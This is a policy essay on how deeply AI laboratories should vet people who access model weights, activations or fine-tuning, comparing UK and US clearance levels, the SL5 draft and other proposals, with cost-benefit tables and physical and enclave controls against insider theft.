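If a company keeps its custodians to the low tens, as some of RAND's experts wanted, the custodians would spend much of their time escorting researchers. Clearing hundreds of researchers to SenL-5 would avoid this, but many more people could then enter the most protected rooms unescorted. That would weaken the barrier around the weights, though it need not break the experts' limit, because clearance does not by itself authorise anyone to handle the weights.

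Vetting someone who reads activations as strictly as a custodian of weights also seems excessive, because the reader could take away less. The counterargument is that a researcher's program in an enclave runs on machines that hold the weights. A program presented as reading activations might copy something else, and a state attacker could hide the copying well. This risk justifies tight control of programs more clearly than deep vetting of the people who write them, since a reviewer can inspect and reject a program before it runs. The counterargument applies only to models that a company has designated as covered.

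### Can a private company vet this deeply?

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but they doubt whether it is strong enough. They describe private vetting as "inherently limited" and list it first among their open questions.

A company can copy only part of government vetting. The employer of Daniel, the British database engineer, could interview him and his referees and, with his consent, buy a credit report. It could not see the Security Service's record on his flatmate or look up the foreign businessman in intelligence files. Interviews are the most laborious part of Developed Vetting, yet a company can imitate them more easily than a search of secret records, which takes an official far less effort.

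Those records matter a great deal for the attacker the draft addresses. An intelligence service with years to prepare would probably send someone with no debts and good references.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a web version of this part of the standard, describes vetting at the highest levels as "an active area of research" and gives two ways companies could pursue it. In a formal partnership, the government would investigate and adjudicate using its existing authority. This would give the strongest assurance, but the government has to agree and may need new legal powers. Alternatively, companies could run the SenL scheme themselves without the government, although it would work much better if agencies shared information.

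A company that runs the scheme alone is both sponsor and adjudicator, so it decides whether an engineer is safe while also wanting to fill the post quickly. The Foreign Office was in the same position when it cleared Peter Mandelson against UKSV's advice. The draft's treatment of buildings has a similar weakness, because the company's own security chief certifies the Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

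Their main safeguard against weak vetting is the two-person rule, which they consider particularly important because private checks may miss a sophisticated spy. If one custodian in 1,000 would misuse access, and each did so independently, the chance that both members of a given pair were corrupt would be one in a million. The real risk is higher because a corrupt custodian can deceive an honest one, as Snowden did when he persuaded colleagues to share their credentials, and a foreign service that has recruited one person may recruit another. Splitting a key between two people helps only if the second person checks what they are approving.

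The law may also restrict the scheme. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether companies could lawfully carry out the planned monitoring in California, where many of them are based, or in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. They also have not settled what would count as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices, which is a large part of the problem for a company with researchers from dozens of countries.

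### Three depths for foreign staff

In July 2026, Just Security proposed a simpler scheme that begins with those foreign employees. The scheme responds to the June controls on Anthropic's models and borrows from how other industries already handle export law.

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have managed this for decades with technology control plans, written procedures that set out who may access the technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

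A Just Security article adapts the plan to AI models. A chipmaker can log who opened a controlled file, but an unreleased model might produce controlled information that isn't in any file, for example during a test of its knowledge of chemical weapons. The article therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. It also proposes three levels of vetting.

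| Who | Check |
|---|---|
| Most foreign employees | Their status, and whether they appear on government lists |
| People who query unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking abilities | A review of their contacts with particular countries |
| The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | The closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD-4 |

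The grading follows the US government's practice of rating jobs by the damage their holders could do, as in the eCFR's three sensitivity levels. The middle check comes from the arms export rules, which cover "substantive contacts" such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. For the deepest check, Just Security singles out foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability from the SEAD-4 guidelines.

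This proposal asks much less of most staff than the SL5 Standard does. It checks only the status and name of most employees, while the SL5 Standard has staff at SenL-1 complete a long disclosure form. The proposal also partly accounts for the kind of access, with different checks for querying an unreleased model and for moving its weights.

The Just Security proposal does not clearly cover activations or fine-tuning. It does not mention activations, so a company would have to decide whether reading them is more like querying an unreleased model or having the weights. Fine-tuning is ambiguous because a researcher who trains away refusals in her own copy on the company's servers has disabled safeguards. Read literally, the proposal would put her among the most deeply vetted, but its wording about disabling safeguards probably refers to people who can switch them off for every customer.

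The proposal focuses on foreigners because export law treats release to a foreign person differently from release to a citizen. One objection is that Snowden and Teixeira were American. A company could apply the same three depths of vetting to everyone, though a review of foreign contacts would reveal little about an American with a grievance.

Repeated reviews of Linwei Ding's foreign business ties might have exposed his dealings with Chinese start-ups. But Just Security mentions continuous vetting only for the most sensitive roles, and its three levels of vetting depend mainly on access to models rather than to files like the ones he took. The article does treat access to source code as sensitive, so a company could decide on its own to extend the deeper checks to people like him.

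The contacts review could also flag many honest people. Just Security cites a count showing that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China. Many of them presumably visit family there and keep in touch with old classmates, and the review looks for this kind of regular travel and continuing contact. The test was designed to identify a risk of diversion, so a reviewer would need to ask who the contacts are and what they want. If the company refused everyone with such ties, it would come close to the nationality-based ban that the proposal is meant to replace.

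Vetting also cannot settle every case under export law. Existing exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the government's policy under the arms export rules is to deny licences for them. Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep some employees out of tests meant to draw weapons-related answers from a model, whatever their personal record, but expects this to affect few roles because most staff never need controlled information.

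### State law, and an offer of federal help

California's law on investigative reports complicates deeper checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell the person the nature and scope of the investigation, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments of themselves.

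Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Alternatively, Congress could override the state procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which preceded the June controls, directed the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, a period that ended on 3 October. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and better security for data centres, so an agency could comply without vetting anyone.

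The memorandum also creates no new power to investigate private employees, because agencies must carry it out under existing law. The SL5 Task Force thinks a full partnership may need new legal authority, so the government might only check names against its files, without the interviews and adjudication of a complete investigation. Even a name check would give Daniel's employer information it could not get on its own.

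If the company received a recommendation without reasons, it would not know whether the concern was serious or something minor, such as a relative's old address, and so could not judge whether closer monitoring would be enough. The employee might lose a job without being able to correct a mistake. Neither the memorandum nor Just Security describes an appeal like the one open to existing British staff, and adding one would solve much of the problem.

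Some companies may also hesitate to depend on the government for decisions about their staff. Under the same memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic was already in dispute with the government over military uses of its models. Participation is voluntary, which limits the pressure on companies, but a company that came to rely on federal vetting would find it harder to withdraw.

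### Screening outside evaluators

Hurel and colleagues consider outside evaluators, whom the other proposals mostly don't discuss. Their safeguards include "security screening of personnel" to protect against theft of a model and "third-party vetting" to protect against someone using it to cause harm. They make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for both. They also suggest tiers of access based on clearance or the scope of the evaluation, which developers alone would be responsible for setting.

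The recommendations do not specify how thorough any of this screening should be. An evaluation firm could meet them by confirming its employees' identities, or by interviewing their former neighbours. Because the tiers may depend on clearance *or* scope, a developer could base them on the type of test and never check anyone's background.

Hurel and colleagues leave the depth of screening open, which can be defended because the same job title can involve very different access, and because they wanted to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary before they agree on standards. They also pair screening with safeguards that do not depend on judging character, such as systems that prevent exports, logs of each session and credentials that expire automatically. They suggest assessing an evaluation firm's security before giving it access, which would catch a firm that stores its results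 carelessly even if all its staff were honest.

The list has no separate entry for tampering with a model, which the Access–Risk Matrix rates as the greatest danger. It includes fine-tuning in a sealed environment only as a protection against people bypassing safeguards. A developer following the list would have to decide for itself how closely to vet an evaluator who could alter the released copy of the model.

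## Would each vetting depth be proportionate to each kind of access?

Governments, AI companies and the groups advising them agree on the main principle of graded vetting, which is that the more damage a person could do, the more an organisation should find out about them before giving them access.

Vetting also continues after people start work. British departments review clearances, US agencies monitor records, and the SL5 draft would have companies rescreen all staff at least every 18 months. At its highest grade, the draft also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on a model. The National Security Agency adopted a similar rule after Edward Snowden's leaks. The agency requires two authorised people to sign off decisions about sensitive data and high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

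The systems differ over who investigates, which records the investigator may search, and whether a person can ask for vetting without a sponsor.

| System | Who investigates | What they can search | Can someone apply without a sponsor? | Checks in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK levels | UKSV, after the employer's baseline check | Police, credit and Security Service records; interviews at DV | No | Formal reviews, mostly every 7 to 10 years |
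| US tiers | Mostly DCSA | Federal, police and credit records; interviews at the upper tiers | No | Continuous record checks |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes | The AI company, and the applicant's employer at some tiers | Identity and business documents | Yes, individuals can apply for the lowest tier | The company can monitor prompts and answers |
| SL5 draft | The AI company | A long disclosure form and lawful private sources; interviews at the top two levels | No, it covers the company's own posts | Rescreening every 13 to 18 months, and monitoring |

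A company can ask the same vetting questions as a government, but it has no right to search intelligence files. However, the university researcher could apply to OpenAI's programme herself, whereas a government would vet her only after an organisation with a post to fill requested it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, comes close to recommending that companies copy the levels. It proposes adapting US personnel clearances, and the facility clearances that approve a contractor's premises, for laboratories that build frontier models. Clearance levels would determine who may use sensitive systems and model weights. The agenda ranks this idea tenth for cost-effectiveness and acknowledges that some parts of government vetting do not suit unclassified private work.

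### Matching the levels to the kinds of access

The obvious way to copy the levels is to put both scales in order and match them.

| Kind of access | UK level | US tier | What the check mainly covers | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | BPSS | Tier 1 | Identity, recent work, convictions | Too much for an ordinary customer; says little about the purpose of someone using a version without refusal training |
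| Activations | SC | Tier 3 | Also debts and security records | Says little about whether the person will pass on what she learns |
| Fine-tuning | SC | Tier 3 | Also debts and security records | Ignores the company's ability to watch the work and delete the result |
| Weights | DV | Tier 5 | Also private life, and the views of people who know the applicant | Treats someone who runs a program on the weights like someone who holds a copy |

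The match leaves out the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), which comes between the BPSS and the SC in Britain. The CTC screens for links to terrorism and is not meant to control access to sensitive information. A laboratory that used every British level in order might still assign it to activations, since they seem more sensitive than queries and less sensitive than weights.

The CTC would suit querying a model without refusal training better than it would suit reading activations. Departments use it partly for posts that give access to material terrorists would find useful, and a capable model that answers questions about biological weapons is arguably such material. An evaluator querying that model might therefore need a CTC, while a colleague reading the activations of the ordinary version would not. Because the vetting levels do not form a single scale of trust, a laboratory cannot simply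 rank the kinds of access and match them to the levels in order.

Requiring the same vetting level for activations and fine-tuning causes a different problem, because the company can watch and undo fine-tuning on its own service but cannot recall activations that the researcher has exported. The SC's financial checks are at least relevant to exported activations, because a researcher in debt might sell what she has learned about the model's design. They are much less relevant to fine-tuning, where the more likely harm is that the researcher gets dangerous answers for her own use.

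Matching vetting depth to the kind of access also ignores differences between models. Governments classify documents individually and can lower a document's classification when the secret no longer matters. A laboratory that set one fixed vetting level for access to activations would require the same vetting for every model, like a government that gave all its documents the same classification. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this by keeping lower-risk models outside their Weight Enclaves.

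Models lose their sensitivity quickly, because open models catch up in an estimated three to seven months or so. The whole US vetting process for a high-risk post takes almost five months on average, so a laboratory that began a deep check when it released a model might finish just as open models caught up. Deep vetting therefore makes sense only for people who will work on a succession of new models, not for an outsider who wants to study one model once.

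### A sum for 200 researchers

Suppose a laboratory already makes a baseline check on everyone. It has 200 researchers who want deeper access, and it is deciding whether to add a middle check, similar to an SC or Tier 3, or a deep one, similar to DV or Tier 5. For each applicant, the added check is worth its cost if:

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c* + *m* × *w* + *r* × *v*

As before, the left side multiplies the chance of misuse, the chance that the check stops it and the harm prevented. On the right, *c* is the fee and staff time, *m* the months of waiting, *w* the value of the work lost each month, *r* the chance of losing an honest researcher, and *v* the value lost if that happens. Honest researchers may be ineligible, give up or wrongly fail the check.

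Every input in the table below is an assumption. The waiting times are close to UKSV's target for an SC and the recent US average for high-risk posts. The number of researchers lost to the deep check is close to 32, the number of honest people the National Research Council's example test would flag in a group of 200 at its sensitive setting.

| Assumption or result | Middle check | Deep check |
|---|---|---|
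| Applicants who would misuse access | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the check stops one of them | 10% | 25% |
| Fee and staff time per person | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Months of waiting | 1 | 5 |
| Work lost per month of waiting | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Honest researchers lost, out of 200 | 4 | 30 |
| Cost of losing one researcher | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| **Total cost** | **£3.4 million** | **£21 million** |
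| **Expected misuses stopped** | **0.02** | **0.05** |
| **Harm per misuse at which the check breaks even** | **£170 million** | **£420 million** |

On these assumptions, the middle check is worth its cost if one misuse would cause more than £170 million of harm. The deep check costs £17.6 million more than the middle one and stops another 0.03 misuses, so it is worth the extra cost only if one misuse would cause more than about £590 million of harm.

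The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new break-even harm for the deep check, which was £420 million.

| Assumption changed | Lower value | Break-even harm | Higher value | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would misuse access | 1 in 10,000 | £4.2 billion | 1 in 100 | £42 million |
| Chance that the check stops one | 5% | £2.1 billion | 50% | £210 million |
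| Months of waiting | 1 | £260 million | 12 | £700 million |
| Honest researchers lost | 5 | £270 million | 70 | £660 million |
| Fee and staff time | £5,000 | £400 million | £20,000 | £460 million |

Whether deep vetting is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of bad actors, which changes the result by a factor of 100, and on the chance that the check works, which changes it by a factor of ten. Nobody has measured the share of bad actors among AI researchers or published the chance that the check works. The fee hardly matters, so a laboratory that wanted to make deep vetting more worthwhile would do better to shorten the wait and lose fewer honest researchers than to negotiate a cheaper investigation.

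The laboratory could plausibly lose 70 of its 200 researchers if it copies government rules on nationality. About 140 of them would have been born or educated abroad if its staff matched the 70% estimate that Just Security cites, and the laboratory would lose 70 if half of that group could not qualify.

The size of the group does not affect the break-even harm, because costs and benefits both rise with each applicant, but it does affect the total risk. Cutting the group from 200 to 20 would remove 90% of the expected misuse, whereas the deep check would stop only 25%. Such a cut may be less disruptive than it sounds. Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories would not require direct read access to a full frontier model's weights.

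The calculation may understate the value of vetting because it uses the average harm, while a company might reasonably pay more than that to avoid a rare disaster from which it could not recover. It also leaves out deterrence, which would raise the number of misuses stopped. But it may overstate the value of vetting because it assumes that an applicant's chance of misusing access is unrelated to the chance of catching them. A foreign intelligence service would probably send people chosen to pass, so the check might work worst on the applicants who could do the most harm.

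### Controlling the place instead of the person

A background check is meant to predict what someone will do with access. A company can also limit what anyone could do, whatever their intentions, by controlling where and how they work.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, argue for this approach partly because of a leak of a model from the French AI company Mistral in January 2024. Mistral had reportedly shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. If a company responded by giving outsiders only query access, serious audits would be impossible.

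They propose secure reading rooms instead, like those governments use for compartmented intelligence. An auditor hands over her phone and belongings, works on the full model inside, and takes no storage device or paper in or out. A milder version is a locked-down laptop with no usable ports that connects only to the company's research system. The company can lock the laptop remotely if it notices unusual activity.

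These measures work because a screen carries far less data than a cable. A thief who photographed one screen of 5,000 characters every second would need about 17 years to copy a two-terabyte model. Filming dense patterns of pixels would be much faster, so the company also has to keep cameras out. It can do that in a guarded room but not in the home of a researcher using a locked-down laptop.

Volkov and colleagues believe that such rooms could easily be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI researchers, but they did not calculate the cost. They also left open how much the inconvenience would slow auditors down, whether by 20% or by a factor of ten. A room that halved a researcher's output for a year would take away more research time than the five-month wait for vetting assumed above. The rooms' computers could offset this loss, because they would need to be powerful enough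 to run frontier models, and academics often cannot afford such machines.

An isolated computing environment can do much the same without the guards. The SL5 draft limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave, which only works if the model is much larger than the outputs researchers need. Text answers are easily small enough, but activations may not be. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer, each value taking two bytes, one fragment of text produces two megabytes of activations. A million fragments would produce two terabytes, as much as the weights in the earlier example.

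Researchers can get around this by analysing activations inside the enclave and exporting only the results. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results and extracting only the necessary information before export. A researcher looking for sandbagging could train her probe inside the enclave and take out its accuracy scores, but she could not explore the data freely with her own tools.

Another option is hardware that keeps a model encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that runs it. Hurel and colleagues recommend it for access to weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must first become more efficient on large computations and easier to run. They note that these secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

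The table compares the main controls.

| Control | Why it reduces the need for vetting | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | A thief has to get a device past the guards | Researchers can remember small secrets; a corrupt guard or administrator can help |
| Enclave with an output limit | Copying the whole model takes weeks or longer | Dangerous answers are short enough to pass |
| Analysis without export | The researcher never holds the activations | A program can hide data in its permitted results |
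| Logged sessions | The company can notice misuse and stop it | Nobody reads the logs, or misuse looks like research |
| Two-person access | One corrupt person cannot act alone | The second person approves without checking, or is also corrupt |

Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips cannot prevent someone from combining individually authorised operations to smuggle data out. Reviewers therefore have to consider what programs do together, which is harder than approving each one separately. For two-person access, the NIST catalogue that the draft builds on suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

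Controlling the location protects least against someone who wants know-how rather than the model. A company can keep weights in one protected place, but know-how is much harder to contain, as RAND's report on algorithmic insights points out. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A background check would not detect this, because it can happen even when the evaluator is honest.

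An organisational rule may help more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. An evaluation firm could bar staff who study one company's model from doing commercial work for that company's rivals.

A controlled room or enclave also has administrators who write the export rules, hold the encryption keys or read the logs, and they could switch off the protections that reduce the risk from everyone else. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both had this kind of job. Secure environments therefore reduce the vetting most researchers need, but they concentrate the risk in a small group whom the company should vet more deeply.

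The next table includes this in the calculation, using invented figures for the harm that remains once the controls are in place. It shows which check has the best result at each of three misuse rates.

| Access | Assumed harm per misuse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a leading model's weights, or the power to switch off the controls around them | £1 billion | Baseline only | Deep | Deep |
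| Running approved programs on the weights in an enclave | £50 million | Baseline only | Baseline only | Middle |
| Fine-tuning on the company's service | £30 million | Baseline only | Baseline only | Middle |
| Reading activations through an interface that limits exports | £20 million | Baseline only | Baseline only | Middle |

The controls change the result as much as the rate of misuse does. If 1 in 1,000 applicants would misuse access, the same researcher would need the deep check to receive the weights but only the baseline check if the company ran her programs in an enclave. Doubling or halving the harm in the last two rows would not change which check is best at the two lower rates of misuse. At 1 in 100 it usually would, so a laboratory that expects that much misuse needs more careful figures. If fewer than about 1 in 1,700 applicants would misuse access, the deep check is no longer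 the best choice even for the top row.

### The case for copying the government levels

Government vetting levels have some advantages that a new private scheme would lack. Officials have used them for decades, and courts, audits and public scandals have tested the rules. Adjudicators in the United States must link a refusal to a published guideline, and existing British staff can appeal to an independent panel. An AI company inventing its own levels would have to build these safeguards itself, and might not offer appeals unless required to.

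The two governments' long use of the levels does not prove that they work. Neither publishes enough to show how many harmful insiders its checks catch, and the levels were designed for officials handling state secrets. A company could also adopt the published guidelines and the right of appeal without adopting the levels.

A more practical advantage is that, if every laboratory accepted the same clearance, an evaluator could pass one investigation and then work with several companies. Evaluators could then move between companies in days, as officials sometimes can between US agencies. Companies also have a precedent for relying on a government's decision. According to Just Security, US arms export rules permit certain transfers to foreign staff if the employer uses a clearance from the government of the country where the employer is based, instead of screening them itself.

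Even US agencies do not always accept each other's clearance decisions, and there is little in a clearance to show how close the decision was. The laboratories could still get much of the benefit of shared vetting by agreeing on a common baseline for evaluators and recognising each other's results.

The best reason to involve the government is its access to state records. For a laboratory that expects foreign intelligence services to plant or recruit staff, these records may be more useful than everything else in the investigation. A check of names against government files, with a short explanation and a right to challenge the result, would cover the part of vetting that the laboratory cannot do itself, so it would not need the whole government system.

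An outside investigator would also be less tempted to approve someone just to fill a post, although the Mandelson affair shows that the benefit depends on who makes the final decision. A company could get some of that benefit by giving the decision to staff who do not answer to the hiring team.

### The case against

The sponsorship rule would exclude many of the people whom AI companies most need to hear from, including university researchers without a government contract. If the law let laboratories sponsor evaluators, each laboratory would choose who could qualify to examine its models. A public body such as AISI could solve much of the problem by sponsoring independent researchers, if it had the staff and authority.

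A nationality rule would exclude more researchers. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and investigators probably could not complete background checks on many of them, according to AI Frontiers. Just Security reports that 72% of AI researchers who studied in China now work at US institutions, and that Beijing is recruiting abroad. A rule meant to protect against China could therefore send know-how there by pushing these researchers out.

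Defenders of nationality rules can reply that a government cannot properly investigate someone's past in a country that does not cooperate with it, and that export law may restrict the same people anyway. This argument is serious for the few posts with control over the weights, but much weaker for a researcher who reads activations under supervision, because the company can limit the harm she could do without knowing everything about her past.

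Vetting could also shut out critics. Developed Vetting includes questions about an applicant's general political views, and adjudicators must judge character. A researcher who had publicly attacked a laboratory or a government's AI policy might reasonably fear that a refusal was retaliation, or might not apply. Kembery and colleagues warn that restricting access too much can concentrate power and stifle research, and that companies may lack the incentive to govern access responsibly.

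Governments would say their rules forbid refusing applicants for lawful criticism, but an applicant cannot check whether officials followed those rules if they give no reasons. Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the company would reduce the danger of such refusals. Deeper and more subjective checks increase it, which is another reason to use them for as few people as possible.

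In practice, vetting may fail most often by giving false reassurance. Teixeira's unit relied too much on his clearance, and a laboratory that announced its staff had "government-level vetting" might likewise be slower to fix its export controls. A company can guard against this by giving cleared staff only the access their work requires.

These arguments favour copying the principle behind government vetting levels and some of the procedures, such as published criteria, appeals, reviews in post and a named sponsor responsible for each person. They do not favour copying each level as a fixed set of checks, except for a small group of custodians, for whom something close to Developed Vetting or Tier 5 is reasonable.

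### Weights

If a model is ahead of open ones, a company should not give outsiders a copy of the model's weights, however deeply it has vetted the recipients. Even the assumed deep check misses three bad actors in four, and the company cannot see or undo what they do with a copy. If the research requires changing the weights directly, the researcher should do it on the company's own systems. Once open models have caught up, outsiders need little more than the baseline check to receive the weights, unless the weights reveal design secrets that newer models still use.

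Company staff who could move the weights or switch off the controls around them are the best candidates for deep vetting. It would be proportionate to interview them and people who know them, review their finances, recheck their records regularly and ask the government to search its files. There should be few enough of them for the company to do this well, perhaps the low tens that some of RAND's experts suggested. Two-person approval should apply to them however good their vetting results are, because vetting will miss some people and others will change after passing it.

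Researchers who only run approved programs inside an enclave do not need the same depth of vetting. A baseline check, proof of their work and a review of every program should usually be enough. A company with evidence that foreign intelligence services are targeting it could reasonably add a mid-level check covering finances and foreign contacts, because a higher rate of misuse makes that check worthwhile.

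### Activations

Neither SC nor Tier 3 seems proportionate for a researcher who reads activations through the company's interface for a few weeks. The company should confirm who she is, who employs her and what she is investigating, and ask which rival developers she or her employer works for. Neither government check covers this last question, though it bears directly on whether she might take know-how to a competitor.

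The company can manage most of the remaining risk from a researcher who records a model's activations by limiting how many layers and prompts she records and keeping the analysis on its own machines. She poses more of a risk if she needs to take home bulk activations from an unreleased model, but a secure room would address that better than a Security Check (SC) would. A mid-level check makes more sense for someone who will study one new model after another for years, because that person will gather far more know-how and the company can spread the cost and delay over a longer period.

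### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the company's own servers usually needs the least additional vetting of the three, although the Access–Risk Matrix rates changes to a model's internals as the riskiest access overall. An evaluator who already has a version without refusal training gains little from removing refusals again, so the company should not check her a second time. If an evaluator has only the public version, the company should check her as it would for query access without safeguards before letting her fine-tune. For a model that could help with weapons, this might include a terrorism check if the government offered one.

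Running a Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check on every ordinary fine-tuning customer would cost more than it is worth because there are so many of them. The money is better spent on identity checks, screening the training data and testing the fine-tuned model, even though some harmful training will get through. The company can also withhold fine-tuning on its most dangerous models until its screening improves.

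This assumes that the fine-tuned model stays separate from the version the company will release. If fine-tuning changes the release version, the company should require a second person to review the work, and should vet whoever does the fine-tuning as deeply as a custodian of the weights, even if that person never has permission to copy files.
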